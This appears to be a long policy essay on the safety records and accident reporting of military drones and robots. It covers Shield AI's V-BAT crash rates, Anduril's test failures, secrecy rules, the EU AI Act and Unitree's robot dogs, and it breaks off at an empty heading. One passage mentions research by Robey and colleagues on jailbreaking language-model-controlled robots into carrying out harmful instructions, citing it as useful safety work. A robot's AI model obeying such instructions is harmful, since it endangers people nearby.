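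Miller also alleges that Shield AI falsified or removed data in its internal mishap reports and used the revised data to help win contracts with the US Navy and five foreign governments. He alleges that the company told the Greek military a V-BAT was flying itself when a person was piloting it. Shield AI says Miller's claims lack merit and that it will defend itself. Miller says he sat on the board that oversees the company's crash investigations until he complained about safety. He would have been well placed there to see changes to the reports, but he also has a personal stake in the outcome.

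He made his claims in a whistleblower complaint, filed in May 2026 with the Labor Department's Office of Administrative Law Judges, and in a separate suit filed on May 28 in federal court in Texas. The suit alleges data fraud, sexual misconduct by an executive and retaliation (Brewer (2026), in *Shield AI Worker Alleges Data Fraud, 'Sexual Violence' By Exec*). As of early December 2026, neither case appears to have led to a public ruling or settlement.

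### How high is the crash rate?

Shield AI says the V-BAT has flown 18,000 hours since 2019. It has not said how many of those hours its own upgraded drones flew during the 18 months in which more than 50 crashed. The most generous assumption is that they flew all of them:

50 / 18,000 × 100,000 ≈ 278 losses per 100,000 flight hours

That is one loss every 360 hours. If the 18,000 hours cover all V-BAT flying, the true rate must be higher, because customers flew some of those hours and the company flew others before the 18 months began. If only 9,000 of the hours count, the rate would be 556 losses per 100,000 hours. Random variation adds less uncertainty. If crashes occur independently, 50 in 18,000 hours are consistent with a long-run rate of roughly 206 to 366 per 100,000 hours.

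A drone this unreliable could still pass the 150-hour flight test that the FAA has suggested for civilian drones. At an average of one crash every 360 hours, it would have about a two in three chance (e^(−150/360) ≈ 0.66) of finishing the test without crashing. Its chance of passing would be lower, because other failures would count too.

The Pentagon's 2002 drone roadmap gives the rates of Class A mishaps, the most serious grade, for several older drones. The Reaper figure below counts aircraft destroyed. It comes from *Shield AI's Drones Crash at 170× the Pentagon's Own UAS Rate*, a Live in the Future blog post that cites the Congressional Research Service.

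| Aircraft | Rate per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|
| Pioneer, early version (RQ-2A) | 363 |
| V-BAT, Shield AI's own fleet | At least 278 |
| Hunter, before 1996 | 255 |
| Pioneer, later version (RQ-2B) | 139 |
| Predator, early version (RQ-1A) | 43 |
| Predator, later version (RQ-1B) | 31 |
| Hunter, from 1996 | 16 |
| F-16, a crewed fighter, around 2002 | 3.5 |
| Reaper, whole service life | 1.61 |

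The V-BAT's minimum rate is about 170 times the Reaper's, as the blog post's title indicates, but the two figures measure different things.

Until 2010, a Class A mishap was one that destroyed an aircraft or did at least $1 million of damage. The U.S. Air Force then raised the cost threshold to $2 million, and it is now $2.5 million. Today's definition also excludes destroyed drones in the Pentagon's three lightest groups, unless the accident meets the cost or injury threshold. Wikipedia's *UAS groups of the United States military* lists the V-BAT in the third group. A V-BAT costs about $1 million, so the military could lose 50 of them in separate accidents without recording a Class A mishap. The two hand injuries probably wouldn't qualify either, because an injury counts as Class A only if it causes death or permanent total disability.

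Shield AI was also testing and training, while most Reaper hours come from long patrols. Drones often crash during takeoff and landing, and a test program involves more of both per flight hour. If each V-BAT flight lasted one hour and each Reaper flight lasted 19, the length of one mission in a U.S. Air Force accident report, the V-BAT would crash once in 360 flights and the Reaper about once in 3,270. The V-BAT's crash rate per flight would still be about nine times as high.

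Counting the missing flight hours would not bring Shield AI's accident rate down to that of the better small drones. To match the Hunter's later rate of 16, its fleet would have had to fly about 312,000 hours in 18 months, which is 17 times the V-BAT's reported total since 2019. The most useful additional figure would be the upgraded fleet's flight hours, split into experimental and routine flights.

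Shield AI's chief financial officer defended the company in 2025 by telling CFO Dive that its drones had been fully mission capable 98.6% of the time on company-operated deployments. That figure describes how often customers had a working system. A crew with a spare drone can lose one and still be ready for the next mission, so the rate can be high even if drones crash often.

### Anduril and the Navy's drone boats

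Anduril's failures became public in late November 2025, when Reuters and The Wall Street Journal published separate reports. Two of its Altius drones had crashed during Air Force tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, one after falling 8,000 feet. A mechanical problem had damaged the engine of its Fury jet during a ground test. In August, a test of its Anvil system, which knocks down other drones, had started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Ukrainian forces had stopped using the Altius in 2024 after it performed badly.

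The most worrying of these failures happened during a Navy exercise off California in May 2025, when more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's software rejected their commands and stopped in the water, where other vessels could have hit them. Sailors later warned of safety violations and possible loss of life.

Anduril replied that it does fail, "a lot," because it develops weapons by testing constantly, fixing what breaks and testing again. It also said the incidents did not reveal fundamental flaws in its technology. Nobody has published a count of its test flights or hours, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate like the V-BAT's.

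Other companies' boats had accidents in the same year. Jeans recalls a series of Navy tests in which unmanned boats smashed into one another. In August 2025, Reuters described two accidents. In one, a drone boat stalled off California, and another hit its side and vaulted over its deck. Two young companies, Saronic and BlackSea, made the boats. A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water, though he declined medical attention. Reuters attributed the accidents to software failures and human error.

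### When is a failed test acceptable?

Engineers often break things on purpose, as when an aircraft maker bends a wing until it snaps to find out how much load it can carry. Such a break isn't considered an accident. Anduril's defense is strongest for failures like this, where the machine breaks under controlled conditions and engineers learn why.

Who is near the machine when it fails matters a great deal. The damaged Fury engine and the Altius crashes appear to have hurt nobody, and most of the V-BAT crashes may have been equally harmless. Grass fires are more serious because they can spread to other people's land and endanger fire crews. The Cessna test is even harder to defend. The two employees may have accepted the risk as part of their work, but a child could not, and his presence contributed nothing to the test. Shield AI could also have tried the detection system against a second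 drone before using an aircraft with people inside. The sailors who lost fingers worked for a customer, and the Romanian official was there for training, so none of them was acting as a professional test pilot.

A company or customer should also respond to warnings. Shield AI did this when it grounded its drones in February 2026, even though that delayed its schedule somewhat. It also changed the landing gear after the 2024 injury and said in a 2025 CFO Dive interview that it had passed two government safety audits. But the interview took place before many of the 50 crashes could have happened, so those audits aren't evidence of the company's later conduct. If Miller is right that the company promoted the Cessna pilot and removed Miller from the review board, its managers were discouraging the warnings that a test program depends on.

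The accident record of the Navy's drone boats is mixed. Someone had already gone overboard before the collision off California, and testing continued within weeks. After the collision, the Pentagon paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of the boats' control software. Anduril's response to the sailors' warnings is not public. A useful response would explain why the boats rejected their commands and whether stopping was the right fallback, since a stopped boat may be safe in open water but dangerous in a busy shipping channel.

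Customers also need to know about failures that could affect them. Anduril's drones crashed in front of the Air Force and its software failed in front of sailors, so it could hardly have hidden those failures from the buyer. Most V-BAT losses, however, happened in Shield AI's own fleet. A foreign navy that heard about only the 10 customer mishaps would think much better of the drone than one that also knew about the other 50.

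The drones that crashed were upgraded V-BATs, the generation Shield AI was selling, and some of them crashed in training. A buyer would want to know at least how many of the crashes came from faults that its own drones might share, though Shield AI could reasonably say that buyers don't need a report on every experimental flight, particularly crashes in configurations it never meant to sell. Falsified reports would be much worse than missing ones, because an officer who decides how close sailors may stand to a landing drone has to trust the maker's figures, and false ones could lead the officer to put them in danger.

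On the available evidence, Anduril's Altius and Fury failures fit the company's description of deliberate, useful failure fairly well. The Cessna flight and the accidents that endangered sailors and the support-boat captain do not. Whether most of the V-BAT crashes fit depends on what Shield AI was testing and what it told its customers.

### How the Pentagon and investors responded

Shield AI is developing the X-BAT, a much larger drone that is meant to fly alongside crewed fighters and should cost about $30 million. Shield AI plans to reuse the V-BAT's flight controls in it, as Reuters learned from a company presentation. When Reuters asked the Pentagon whether this was a concern, a spokesperson replied that the department regards risk as a learning process and has a mandate to "embrace risk, break things, and deliver capabilities at speed and scale."

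Tolerating X-BAT crashes in early tests over an empty range would be sensible, but the spokesperson set no limit on who may be put at risk. A fault in the flight controls that survived into service could endanger the pilot of a nearby aircraft. The press statement doesn't show how carefully the Pentagon's engineers will examine the X-BAT.

The Pentagon has given Shield AI more work despite the accidents. Its Defense Innovation Unit awarded the company a contract for the X-BAT, and on June 17, 2026, twelve days after the Reuters report, Shield AI (2026) announced an Air Force production contract for software to fly a different family of combat drones. The Air Force had probably been preparing that award for months, so we can infer little from the timing about how it viewed the report. The Navy, which had more time to consider the report, added $150 million in October for the X-BAT, which Shield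 AI expected to fly within months (Williams (2026), in *Shield AI expects to fly its unmanned fighter jet within months*).

Tseng said that the 2024 injury delayed the decisions of many potential buyers, and Fortune (2025) reported that it hurt that year's revenue. Shield AI had hoped for more than $400 million in revenue and its first profit in 2025, but by the middle of the year it no longer expected either. The buyers' reaction gave the company a strong financial reason to prevent another injury, but also a reason to keep bad news from buyers, which is why independent accident reports matter.

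Investors were either more forgiving of crashes or less aware of them. They valued Shield AI at $5.3 billion in March 2025 and $12.7 billion in March 2026, though its drones crashed often during that period. The later valuation is about 24 times the revenue the company expects this year.

Miller blames a "Silicon Valley mindset" of faking success until you achieve it, which suggests the influence of venture capital more than the military. But the Pentagon's wish to "break things" could encourage the same behavior, and Shield AI has both venture and military backing, so its record can't show how much each contributed. Civilian projects face similar accusations. *Boeing's autonomous air taxi subsidiary faces a whistleblower lawsuit* (Popa, 2026) describes a claim that Wisk Aero, to meet a deadline, cut software tests required by the FAA and then fired the manager who reported it.

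The Pentagon's 2025 exemption for small drones is an unlikely explanation for the V-BAT's crashes, because the V-BAT is too heavy to qualify.

### Do established contractors do better?

Established contractors have much better accident records than new makers when their drones are mature, but not clearly better ones when their drones are new. According to Task & Purpose, the Air Force has lost 12 Reapers to accidents outside combat since 2021. Their maker, General Atomics, built 575 for the United States over the life of the program. Even if only half of those were still flying in 2021, the Air Force would have lost about 4% of the fleet over several years, compared with a quarter of Shield AI's fleet in 18 months.

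The Reaper benefits from decades of experience with its predecessor, the Predator, which had 78 Class A mishaps between 1994 and October 2010. The U.S. Air Force credits better pilot training and design changes with bringing the Predator's accident rate close to the F-16's. The Hunter's rate fell from 255 to 16. Small drones have also improved with use. The Navy's surveillance services, which fly models such as Boeing's ScanEagle, have passed a million flight hours, according to ASDNews' *US Navy UAS Surpass One Million Hours in ISR Operations* (2025). That is more than 50 times the V-BAT's total. If Shield AI's crashes lead to similar improvements, its accident rate should fall sharply over the next few years.

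A fairer comparison for the V-BAT is the RQ-21A Blackjack, a drone in the same weight group from Boeing's subsidiary Insitu. The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, reviewed the Blackjack's 2014 trials in *RQ-21A Blackjack Small Tactical Unmanned Aircraft System (STUAS)* (2015) and judged it neither effective nor suitable for operations. Only 19 of 45 attempted flights launched on time, completed their missions and stayed as long as planned. The system had to abort about once every 15 flight hours, while the requirement was no more than once every 50.

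The testers also lost a Blackjack on the first flight of the trials, partly because the manual left out important information about how the aircraft's computer behaves in an emergency. One loss in the trials' 233.6 flight hours would be a rate of 428 per 100,000 hours. That is higher than the V-BAT's minimum rate, but a single crash is very weak evidence about the true rate.

Despite its size, Boeing had some of the faults that critics find in startups. The test office had urged the Navy in 2013 to strengthen quality control, but the Navy didn't fully do so, and production defects contributed to the poor results. The maintenance database that field representatives used had accurately recorded only 15 of the 136 unscheduled repairs during the trials. The Marines also sent Blackjacks to support combat operations overseas in May 2014, seven months before the trials ended.

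Unreliable design seems to be a general problem in this weight group. *Group 3 Unmanned Aircraft Systems Maintenance Challenges Within the Naval Aviation Enterprise* (Park, 2017) found that the Navy and Marine Corps spent twice as many maintenance hours per flight on such drones as other US forces did, yet had slightly more accidents. Park, a Marine major, blamed the drones' unreliability and proposed simplifying the maintenance rules and putting the savings into better engineering. His findings support Shield AI's statement that mishaps are common for drones like the V-BAT, and suggest that more procedures don't always make a machine safer.

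Established firms' aircraft also keep flying with parts that have known weaknesses. In 2024 a Reaper lost its propeller and fell into the Mediterranean. General Atomics thought the most likely cause was a retaining ring with a "history of excessive wear and failure," according to *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025). The ring was due for replacement at 3,000 hours and had reached only about half that. The rate of serious accidents across all US military aircraft, most of them from established makers, was 55% higher in fiscal 2024 than four years earlier (AP's *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* (2025)).

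The Reaper and Blackjack differ most clearly from the V-BAT in who investigated their failures. The Air Force examined the lost Reaper and published the likely cause, and an independent office tested the Blackjack and published its faults. Those practices came from the customer, and General Atomics and Boeing might have disclosed much less without them. When Shield AI crashes a drone from its own fleet, it investigates the crash itself.

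## Who gets to learn from a military robot's failure?

When a military robot fails, usually only the armed service that was using it, its maker, and whoever they choose to tell can learn from the failure. Other makers and the public may hear that a drone crashed, but they rarely learn why. By contrast, when an automated car hits a pedestrian on an American street, the company must report the crash to a regulator, which publishes most of the report.

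Separate records make rare faults hard to notice. Suppose five makers use the same motor controller in their drones, it fails once in 10,000 flight hours, and each maker's drones fly 2,000 hours a year. Each maker will wait five years on average for its first failure, and may then dismiss it as bad luck. If the five shared their records, they would see about one failure a year, and after two or three failures they would probably suspect the controller.

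### Classification, markings, export rules and trade secrets

US officials may classify details of a weapon's capabilities or weaknesses if their release could damage national security. To read them, a person needs a security clearance and a job that requires the information. That shuts out most civilian engineers, including those who design warehouse robots for the company that made the weapon. The secrecy is often reasonable, because an enemy could exploit details such as how much jamming makes a drone lose its radio link. But knowing that a drone's propeller keeps turning for several seconds after landing would help makers of similar drones and be of little use to an enemy. An accident report may contain both kinds of information, so officials would have to remove the sensitive details before releasing it.

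Much more military information is unclassified but marked "controlled unclassified information." Agencies use this marking for material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires them to protect, and they share it only for lawful government purposes. The marking alone isn't grounds for denying a request under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* describes a legislative proposal that would let the defense secretary withhold such information if Congress approves it.

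Export rules mainly limit what foreigners can learn. US arms regulations restrict "technical data," which includes information needed to design, build, repair or test a weapon. A detailed explanation of why a military drone's flight controller failed could easily qualify. Sharing it with a foreign engineer counts as an export even if both people work in the same US office, so a company may need a license to discuss a failure with its own foreign employees. Information that is already public is exempt.

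Companies also keep failures from their rivals, who could often make the best use of the information. They have employees sign nondisclosure agreements and ask agencies to withhold commercial secrets. In a 2019 case about grocery stores, the Supreme Court made such requests easier to win by ruling that a company need not prove that release would cause it substantial competitive harm. Makers of civilian robots can use the same protections, so a warehouse robot's failures may be as hard to study as a military robot's.

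### The safety privilege

After a serious accident, the US military often holds two investigations, one to find the cause and prevent another accident, and a second to collect evidence for lawsuits, discipline and public release. No one is allowed to work on both investigations.

A rule called the safety privilege keeps much of the first investigation secret. The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011) applies it to statements witnesses make under an explicit promise of confidentiality, and to the investigators' analysis, including their conclusions about the cause. The privilege does not cover raw flight-recorder data. Officials may not use privileged material to punish anyone or decide who is liable, and they withhold it from courts and people who request records. Semper Admin's *DODI 6055.07*, an online reference for Marines, listed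 the rule as verified in May 2026.

A military contractor may see privileged findings if it needs them for a particular project and signs a nondisclosure agreement, but this exception does not cover a company that makes similar robots for hospitals. A military safety center can release a report after removing everything that identifies the accident, but it must keep the report secret if the accident is too well known to disguise. The accidents that interest other makers most may therefore be the hardest to learn from. The services may release findings that are more than 30 years old.

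The argument for the privilege is that people admit mistakes more readily when the admission can't hurt them. A mechanic who skipped a check because the night shift was short-staffed might hide it from a prosecutor but tell a safety investigator, who could then recommend more staff. The Mobility Forum's *What Every Aircraft Maintainer Needs to Know* (2025) explains that Air Force investigators must tell interviewees that the service doesn't use what they say to punish them. The nuclear experts who defined safety culture had similar reasons for protecting staff who report errors.

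The argument against the privilege is that engineers can't correct a fault they never hear about. Even Air Force mechanics can see the full causes of accidents only after they take a training course and sign a nondisclosure agreement, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force to Help Maintainers Better Understand Mishaps*. In June 2024, Congress was also still waiting for documents about the gearbox of the V-22 Osprey, a part that contributed to a crash that killed eight airmen off Japan in 2023 (Copp (2024), *Congress still waiting on Osprey crash, safety documents from Pentagon*). The privilege may not explain that delay, but under it only the leaders of the two Armed Services committees may review privileged reports. They must do so at a briefing and may not pass on what they read.

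The need for candor is a better reason to withhold witnesses' statements than to withhold investigators' conclusions. For example, the Air Force could announce that the bolts on a propeller guard work loose after 40 hours without naming the mechanic who noticed. Defenders of the privilege could reply that colleagues would guess who had talked, and that investigators would write more cautiously if they expected their conclusions to be published.

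Civil air accident investigations work with less secrecy. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates these accidents and puts relevant witness testimony in its public record. It also publishes its conclusion about the cause, but lawyers can't use that conclusion as evidence in court, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AFI91-206(I)* (2004). Airline travel became very safe under this system, although better engines, training and air traffic control also helped.

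Recent military accident counts are weak evidence of whether secrecy helps, because training, maintenance and flying hours all affect them. Aviation accidents reached a six-year high in fiscal 2024 and declined in 2025 (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*). By July 2026, severe accidents had already passed their total for all of 2025 (Gliha and Freeman, 2026, *Severe non-combat military aviation ‘mishaps’ up from 2025, data shows*).

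The services also split their safety reports among separate systems. CNA (2025), a defense research organization, lists at least six for near misses and hazards, run by different Army, Navy and Air Force offices. In January 2026, the Department of the Air Force told units that they do not have to report any "Class E" events, the lowest category (*DAFMAN 91-224*, 2026).

The military does share some safety information. The Department of Defense tells the services to share lessons with one another, and tells those with large industrial operations to join a data exchange where government and companies warn each other about faulty parts. The services must also check whether safety changes that the FAA orders for civil aircraft would suit similar military ones, but civilian manufacturers can't check whether privileged military findings apply to their own aircraft.

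### One accident under different rules

Suppose the Army shows a 40-pound drone to the public, and the drone veers into the crowd and breaks a visitor's arm. She goes to the hospital, misses two weeks of work and recovers fully. Under the Pentagon's rule this is a Class C mishap, two grades below the most serious.

The Army must investigate the accident and send the data to a central Pentagon system within five working days of entering it in the Army's own system. The rule doesn't require the Army to tell any civilian agency about a single injury like this. If the visitor seems likely to sue, or the accident is likely to attract wide public interest, the Army must also hold a legal investigation, and the visitor or a journalist can request the report from it. If the flight took place under an FAA waiver, the Army must let a representative of the transportation secretary take part in the safety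 investigation. Only the Army can order a change to the drone, though the FAA could withdraw the waiver.

If the maker's own pilot is flying the drone, the Pentagon's rule probably doesn't apply. The rule exempts accidents involving contractors whom the military isn't directly supervising, and the visitor isn't military personnel. The company must instead notify the NTSB immediately, because a broken arm counts as a serious injury under civil aviation rules. For a drone of this size, it must generally also report the injury to the FAA within ten days.

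If an automated car hit the same visitor during a demonstration on a public street, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) would require the company to report the crash within five days of hearing about it, even from an unverified news story. The order applies if the automated system was on at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. If the company later learns something important, it must update the report by the middle of the following month. A company that fails to report risks a fine of up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for related violations.

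| | Drone flown by the Army | Drone flown by its maker | Automated car on a public street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must hear, and when | Army safety staff, then a Pentagon database | NTSB immediately, FAA within 10 days | NHTSA within 5 days |
| What the public can see | The legal investigation, if there is one, on request | The NTSB's findings, if it investigates | Most of the company's report |
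| Who can order a fix | The Army | The FAA, by restricting flights | NHTSA, by ordering a recall |

The car company may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the description of what happened. An engineer at a rival company needs those items most. If NHTSA agrees, the engineer learns that a car hit a pedestrian but not why.

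NHTSA can still use what it knows for everyone's benefit. The Department of Transportation has urged all developers of driverless cars to keep their vehicles out of the way of police, fire trucks and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. In May 2026, NHTSA decided to keep the reporting order unchanged. The order will expire in April 2028 unless NHTSA writes it into permanent regulations, as it plans to do.

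Most other civilian robots have no equivalent reporting requirement. The order covers only vehicles made mainly for public roads, and only crashes on roads the public can use. A company would not have to tell NHTSA if its humanoid broke a visitor's arm at a trade fair, or if its car hit someone on a closed test track.

When a military aircraft collides with a civil one, the NTSB's investigation takes priority, and military members may help but have no say in its conclusion about the cause. This applied after an Army helicopter and an airliner collided in Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. The Army's own report became public in October 2026. Its main finding was that two broken radio transmissions had kept important details from the helicopter crew (Shepardson (2026), in *US Army report cites systematic failures in 2025 helicopter and jet collision*).

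### The injury of May 2026

A V-BAT propeller severed two of a Romanian navy official's fingers on May 12, 2026, and the public learned of it from Reuters more than three weeks later. According to UK Defence Journal, Shield AI did not say which safety procedure was broken, so other V-BAT crews can't tell from its statement what to avoid.

Several reporting rules may not have covered this accident. The Pentagon's rule covers contractors' accidents that hurt Pentagon personnel, which a Romanian official at a company's training exercise probably was not. US workplace law requires employers to report an amputation within 24 hours, but only for their own workers. The FAA's ten-day rule is for drones lighter than the V-BAT. The NTSB's rule may have applied, since it covers serious injuries from heavier drones that companies fly, but UK Defence Journal's account does not mention anyone notifying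 the NTSB.

The US sailor who lost three fingertips to a V-BAT in 2024 had a similar injury, and the Navy investigated it. Its findings on emergency instructions and training are now public, and other makers of drones with exposed propellers can use them. The two cases probably differed more in who employed the victim than in the danger involved.

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, keeps a public database of AI incidents that now includes the Romanian case. Software writes the entries from news articles, so the case would be missing if Reuters had not found the story. The software can also introduce errors. The OECD's *Romanian Naval Officer Severely Injured by Shield AI V-BAT Drone* attributes the injury directly to the use of an AI system, although no public evidence shows that the drone's autonomy contributed to it.

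### What the Pentagon's test office still publishes

Reports from the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, are among the few places where outsiders can read why a military drone failed, as they could with the Blackjack. The law still requires an annual report. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026) has separate entries for large programs, including the Navy's MQ-25 Stingray drone. Only one of its 28 Army entries has an unmanned system in its title, and that system is a family of drones launched from aircraft, not a ground robot.

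The office also plans to draw on more data from contractors' tests and from early versions already in use. This data could reveal faults that formal trials are too short to expose. But outside engineers will benefit only if they can read the results, and in August Navy Times reported that the Pentagon was scrapping the public reports.

### Military robots and the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. EU lawmakers' main reasons were that national security is the member states' responsibility and that international law is a better framework for weapons.

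The word "exclusively" matters for companies that sell to both military and civilian customers. If a maker sells the same walking robot to an army and to warehouses, the Act covers the robot, and the maker must comply before selling it to the warehouses. The Act doesn't apply if the maker sells the robot only to the army. But if the army later lends it to a civilian rescue service, whoever puts it to that use must make sure it complies.

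The Act will require makers of "high-risk" systems, which can include AI that keeps a machine from hitting people, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The normal deadline is 15 days after the maker learns of the incident, or 10 days if someone died. For AI built into machines, these duties were due to begin in August 2027, but in 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028.

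Once the reporting duties begin, a gap will remain for robots sold to both military and civilian customers. If the walking robot fails to detect a soldier in a barracks and crushes his foot, the maker probably won't have to report it, because the army was using the robot for a military purpose. Yet the same software may be running in a hundred warehouses. The Act partly closes this gap. If a maker has reason to think its civilian product breaks the rules, it must correct the product and inform the authorities, wherever it learned of the problem. That works only if the army tells the maker about the accident and the maker's civilian engineers are allowed to know about it.

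### Is robotics research too open?

Robotics advanced quickly partly because researchers publish their papers, code and designs. Some now worry that this openness helps people build weapons. Righetti and Boulanin point to Betaflight, free software for flying small drones, which Ukrainian makers use in attack drones. The Islamic State combined commercial drones with free flight software years earlier. A motivated individual can assemble a crude flying weapon from published designs and shop-bought parts, without the state resources that a nuclear weapon requires.

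They make four proposals:

- Universities should teach the risks of misuse in core robotics courses.
- Funders, journals and conferences should ask for risk assessments and reward good ones.
- The field should screen papers that could do serious harm, and limit access to the most dangerous code and data.
- Researchers and companies should agree on uses they won't support, and write them into their licenses.

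The third would change research most. Biology's preprint servers already screen papers for security risks, and companies that make synthetic genes check who is ordering them. In robotics, users might have to prove who they are and say what they want the code for. Righetti and Boulanin suggest sorting work by risk and leaving the lowest level unrestricted. They rate drone flight software as riskier than surgical robot software because people can misuse it more directly and do harm on a larger scale.

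They also warn that closing research indiscriminately would be "a very damaging response," and safety research shows why. Flight software is easy to misuse, but it also keeps drones from falling on people, and outsiders can find its bugs because they can read the code. If every reader needed approval, fewer people would look for those bugs. Research on attacks can also be misused but is needed for safety. Robey and colleagues, whom Righetti and Boulanin cite, showed how to make robots controlled by language models carry out harmful instructions. A screener might reasonably call that paper dangerous, but manufacturers need it to fix their robots.

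Restricting access to code could also make it subject to US export rules, which exempt published information. Code that only approved users can download may not count as published, so a laboratory that limited access to a drone controller for safety reasons might need a license to share it with a colleague in another country.

Restrictions would do less harm if they applied to finished tools but not to failure reports. A working program that guides a drone to a moving person can help an attacker immediately. A report that a drone's obstacle detector misses people in fog mostly helps engineers, though an attacker could learn something from it too. Righetti and Boulanin want the field to record real cases of misuse so that it can judge where the risks are. The field could record accidents in the same way.

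## Which civilian robots share makers, designs or software with military ones?

Soldiers and civilians now get nearly the same four-legged robots and humanoids. Unitree, a Chinese company, sells robot dogs to the public, and armed versions of its robots have appeared in Chinese military exercises. The US Air Force is trying out a Boston Dynamics robot dog that private companies also buy. Shared hardware like this is easy to find, but it is much harder to find out whether a maker follows the same safety process for military and civilian customers.

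### From an Army program to a $1,600 robot dog

The US Army helped pay for the research behind Unitree's most successful robots. In an August 2026 investigation for Reuters, Martina traced their designs to the Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance, which the Army funded from 2010 to 2020. The alliance's members included the University of Pennsylvania, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Boston Dynamics. The tank maker General Dynamics Land Systems was the main commercial partner.

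In 2016, researchers at Pennsylvania got rid of the heavy central gearboxes of earlier robots and put motors in the legs, which let a robot sense the ground better. They built on work at an MIT laboratory that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had funded. A gearbox that slows a motor by a factor of *N* multiplies its torque by *N*, but it multiplies the motor's inertia, as felt at the leg, by *N*²:

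*J*(leg) = *N*² × *J*(motor)

If engineers cut the gear ratio *N* from 60 to 6, they need a motor with ten times the torque, but each unit of motor inertia adds only a hundredth as much inertia at the leg. The real gain is smaller because a stronger motor has more inertia of its own. With the lower ratio, the leg yields when it lands on a stone, and the robot can estimate the force from the motor's current. A yielding leg also does less harm when it hits someone's shin, so a design the researchers wanted for crossing rough ground also suits robots that work near people.

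These ideas reached China through open publication. Ben Katz's master's thesis at MIT described the motor units of a small robot, Mini Cheetah, months before the laboratory presented the robot in 2019. Within six months of publishing it, he found Chinese companies selling copies of the units. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, had cited MIT's earlier Cheetah robots and the Army-funded Pennsylvania paper in his 2016 thesis. He suggested "defense, security, family and education" as possible uses for his findings.

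People disagree about how much Unitree copied. Katz told Reuters that the dimensions of Unitree's Go robots matched Mini Cheetah's almost "to the millimeter." Unitree says it developed its motors and controllers independently. Joao Ramos, who worked in the same MIT laboratory, said Unitree copied the shape and structure but did its own engineering for mass production. His account fits the dates best, since Wang was working on similar machines before Mini Cheetah existed. The evidence of copying is stronger for the mechanics than for the control methods. On control, Martina reports only that Wang's thesis set out principles consistent with MIT's.

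The designs Unitree drew on came from military research, but no test requirement or other safety practice seems to have come with them. A thesis explains how to build a motor unit, but it doesn't set a failure rate at which a buyer should reject the robot. The Pentagon's system safety standard binds manufacturers through their contracts, and Unitree only read the research, so it inherited neither the Army's hazard analysis nor its tolerance for battlefield losses.

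Gavin Kenneally, one of the Pennsylvania researchers, cofounded Ghost Robotics, which drew on the same research but sold first to the command that oversees the Navy SEALs. Ghost has delivered roughly 1,000 Vision 60 robots, mostly to armed forces and government agencies, at $165,000 or more each. Unitree sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025 alone, and its Go2 costs about a hundredth as much as a Vision 60. Ghost built for harsh conditions and Unitree for a mass market, which suggests that a robot's customers shape it more than the source of the original research money does. The comparison provides little evidence about accidents, though, and much of the price gap comes from Unitree's larger production runs and cheaper suppliers.

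Unitree's civilian robots also have a weakness that a military buyer would probably want fixed. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) covers an investigation by Benn Jordan, who showed that someone could use the Wi-Fi password to run arbitrary commands on a robot. A security hole in a robot that walks around people can put them in physical danger. If the designs had come with a military requirement to resist tampering, it could have made these robots safer for civilians.

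The US government has responded with trade and purchasing restrictions. In June 2026 the Pentagon put Unitree on its list of Chinese military companies, which limits the US military's future use of its technology. In July the Federal Communications Commission banned imports of future foreign-made humanoids and four-legged robots. Neither measure requires safety tests for robots that Americans already own or that American companies make. None of the American researchers who spoke to Reuters wanted the government to keep such work secret, and Katz said cheap motor units had helped the whole field.

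### The pledge not to arm general-purpose robots

Unitree was one of six companies that signed a pledge in October 2022 not to weaponize their general-purpose robots. The others were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics and Open Robotics. People had been posting videos of robots with improvised weapons, and The Robot Report noted that some of those robots came from companies that signed the pledge.

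In the pledge, published in full in Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022), the signers promised not to arm their robots or help others to do so. They also promised to review customers' planned uses "when possible" and to explore technical features that might prevent misuse. They said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defense and law enforcement, and the pledge still allowed them to sell unarmed robots to armies.

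A technical block on weapons would be hard to build. A robot can estimate the weight of its load from the effort of its motors, but that doesn't distinguish a rifle from a camera of the same weight. Screening customers is also difficult for a company that sells thousands of robots through dealers, and nearly impossible for a developer of free software, such as Open Robotics.

Unitree's robots have appeared with weapons several times since. Chinese state television showed a modified Unitree B1 firing an assault rifle. Kharon, a security-risk research firm, reports that B1 robots took part in a joint Chinese-Cambodian exercise, where a Chinese soldier said they could replace people in "reconnaissance and target strikes." Unitree says its products are for civilian use and did not respond to Reuters's request for comment. Anyone can buy a robot and attach a weapon to it, as US Marines did in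 September 2023 when they fitted a rocket launcher to a Unitree Go1.

In the newest case, an armed version of Unitree's wheeled AS2-W appeared in military drills in Mongolia a few weeks before the robot's public debut, according to *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026). If Unitree had not yet put the AS2-W on sale, whoever armed it probably got it from Unitree or a close partner. That would not prove Unitree knew about the weapon, but it would make it hard to believe the company had carefully reviewed the customer's plans.

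The known military work of Boston Dynamics and Agility at an Air Force depot in Georgia is consistent with the pledge, because their robots there are for unarmed maintenance. The pledge as a whole is harder to judge, since the signers named no inspector and set no penalty. It also covers only deliberate harm, so a company could keep it and still sell a humanoid that falls on people.

### How a humanoid maker argues for weapons

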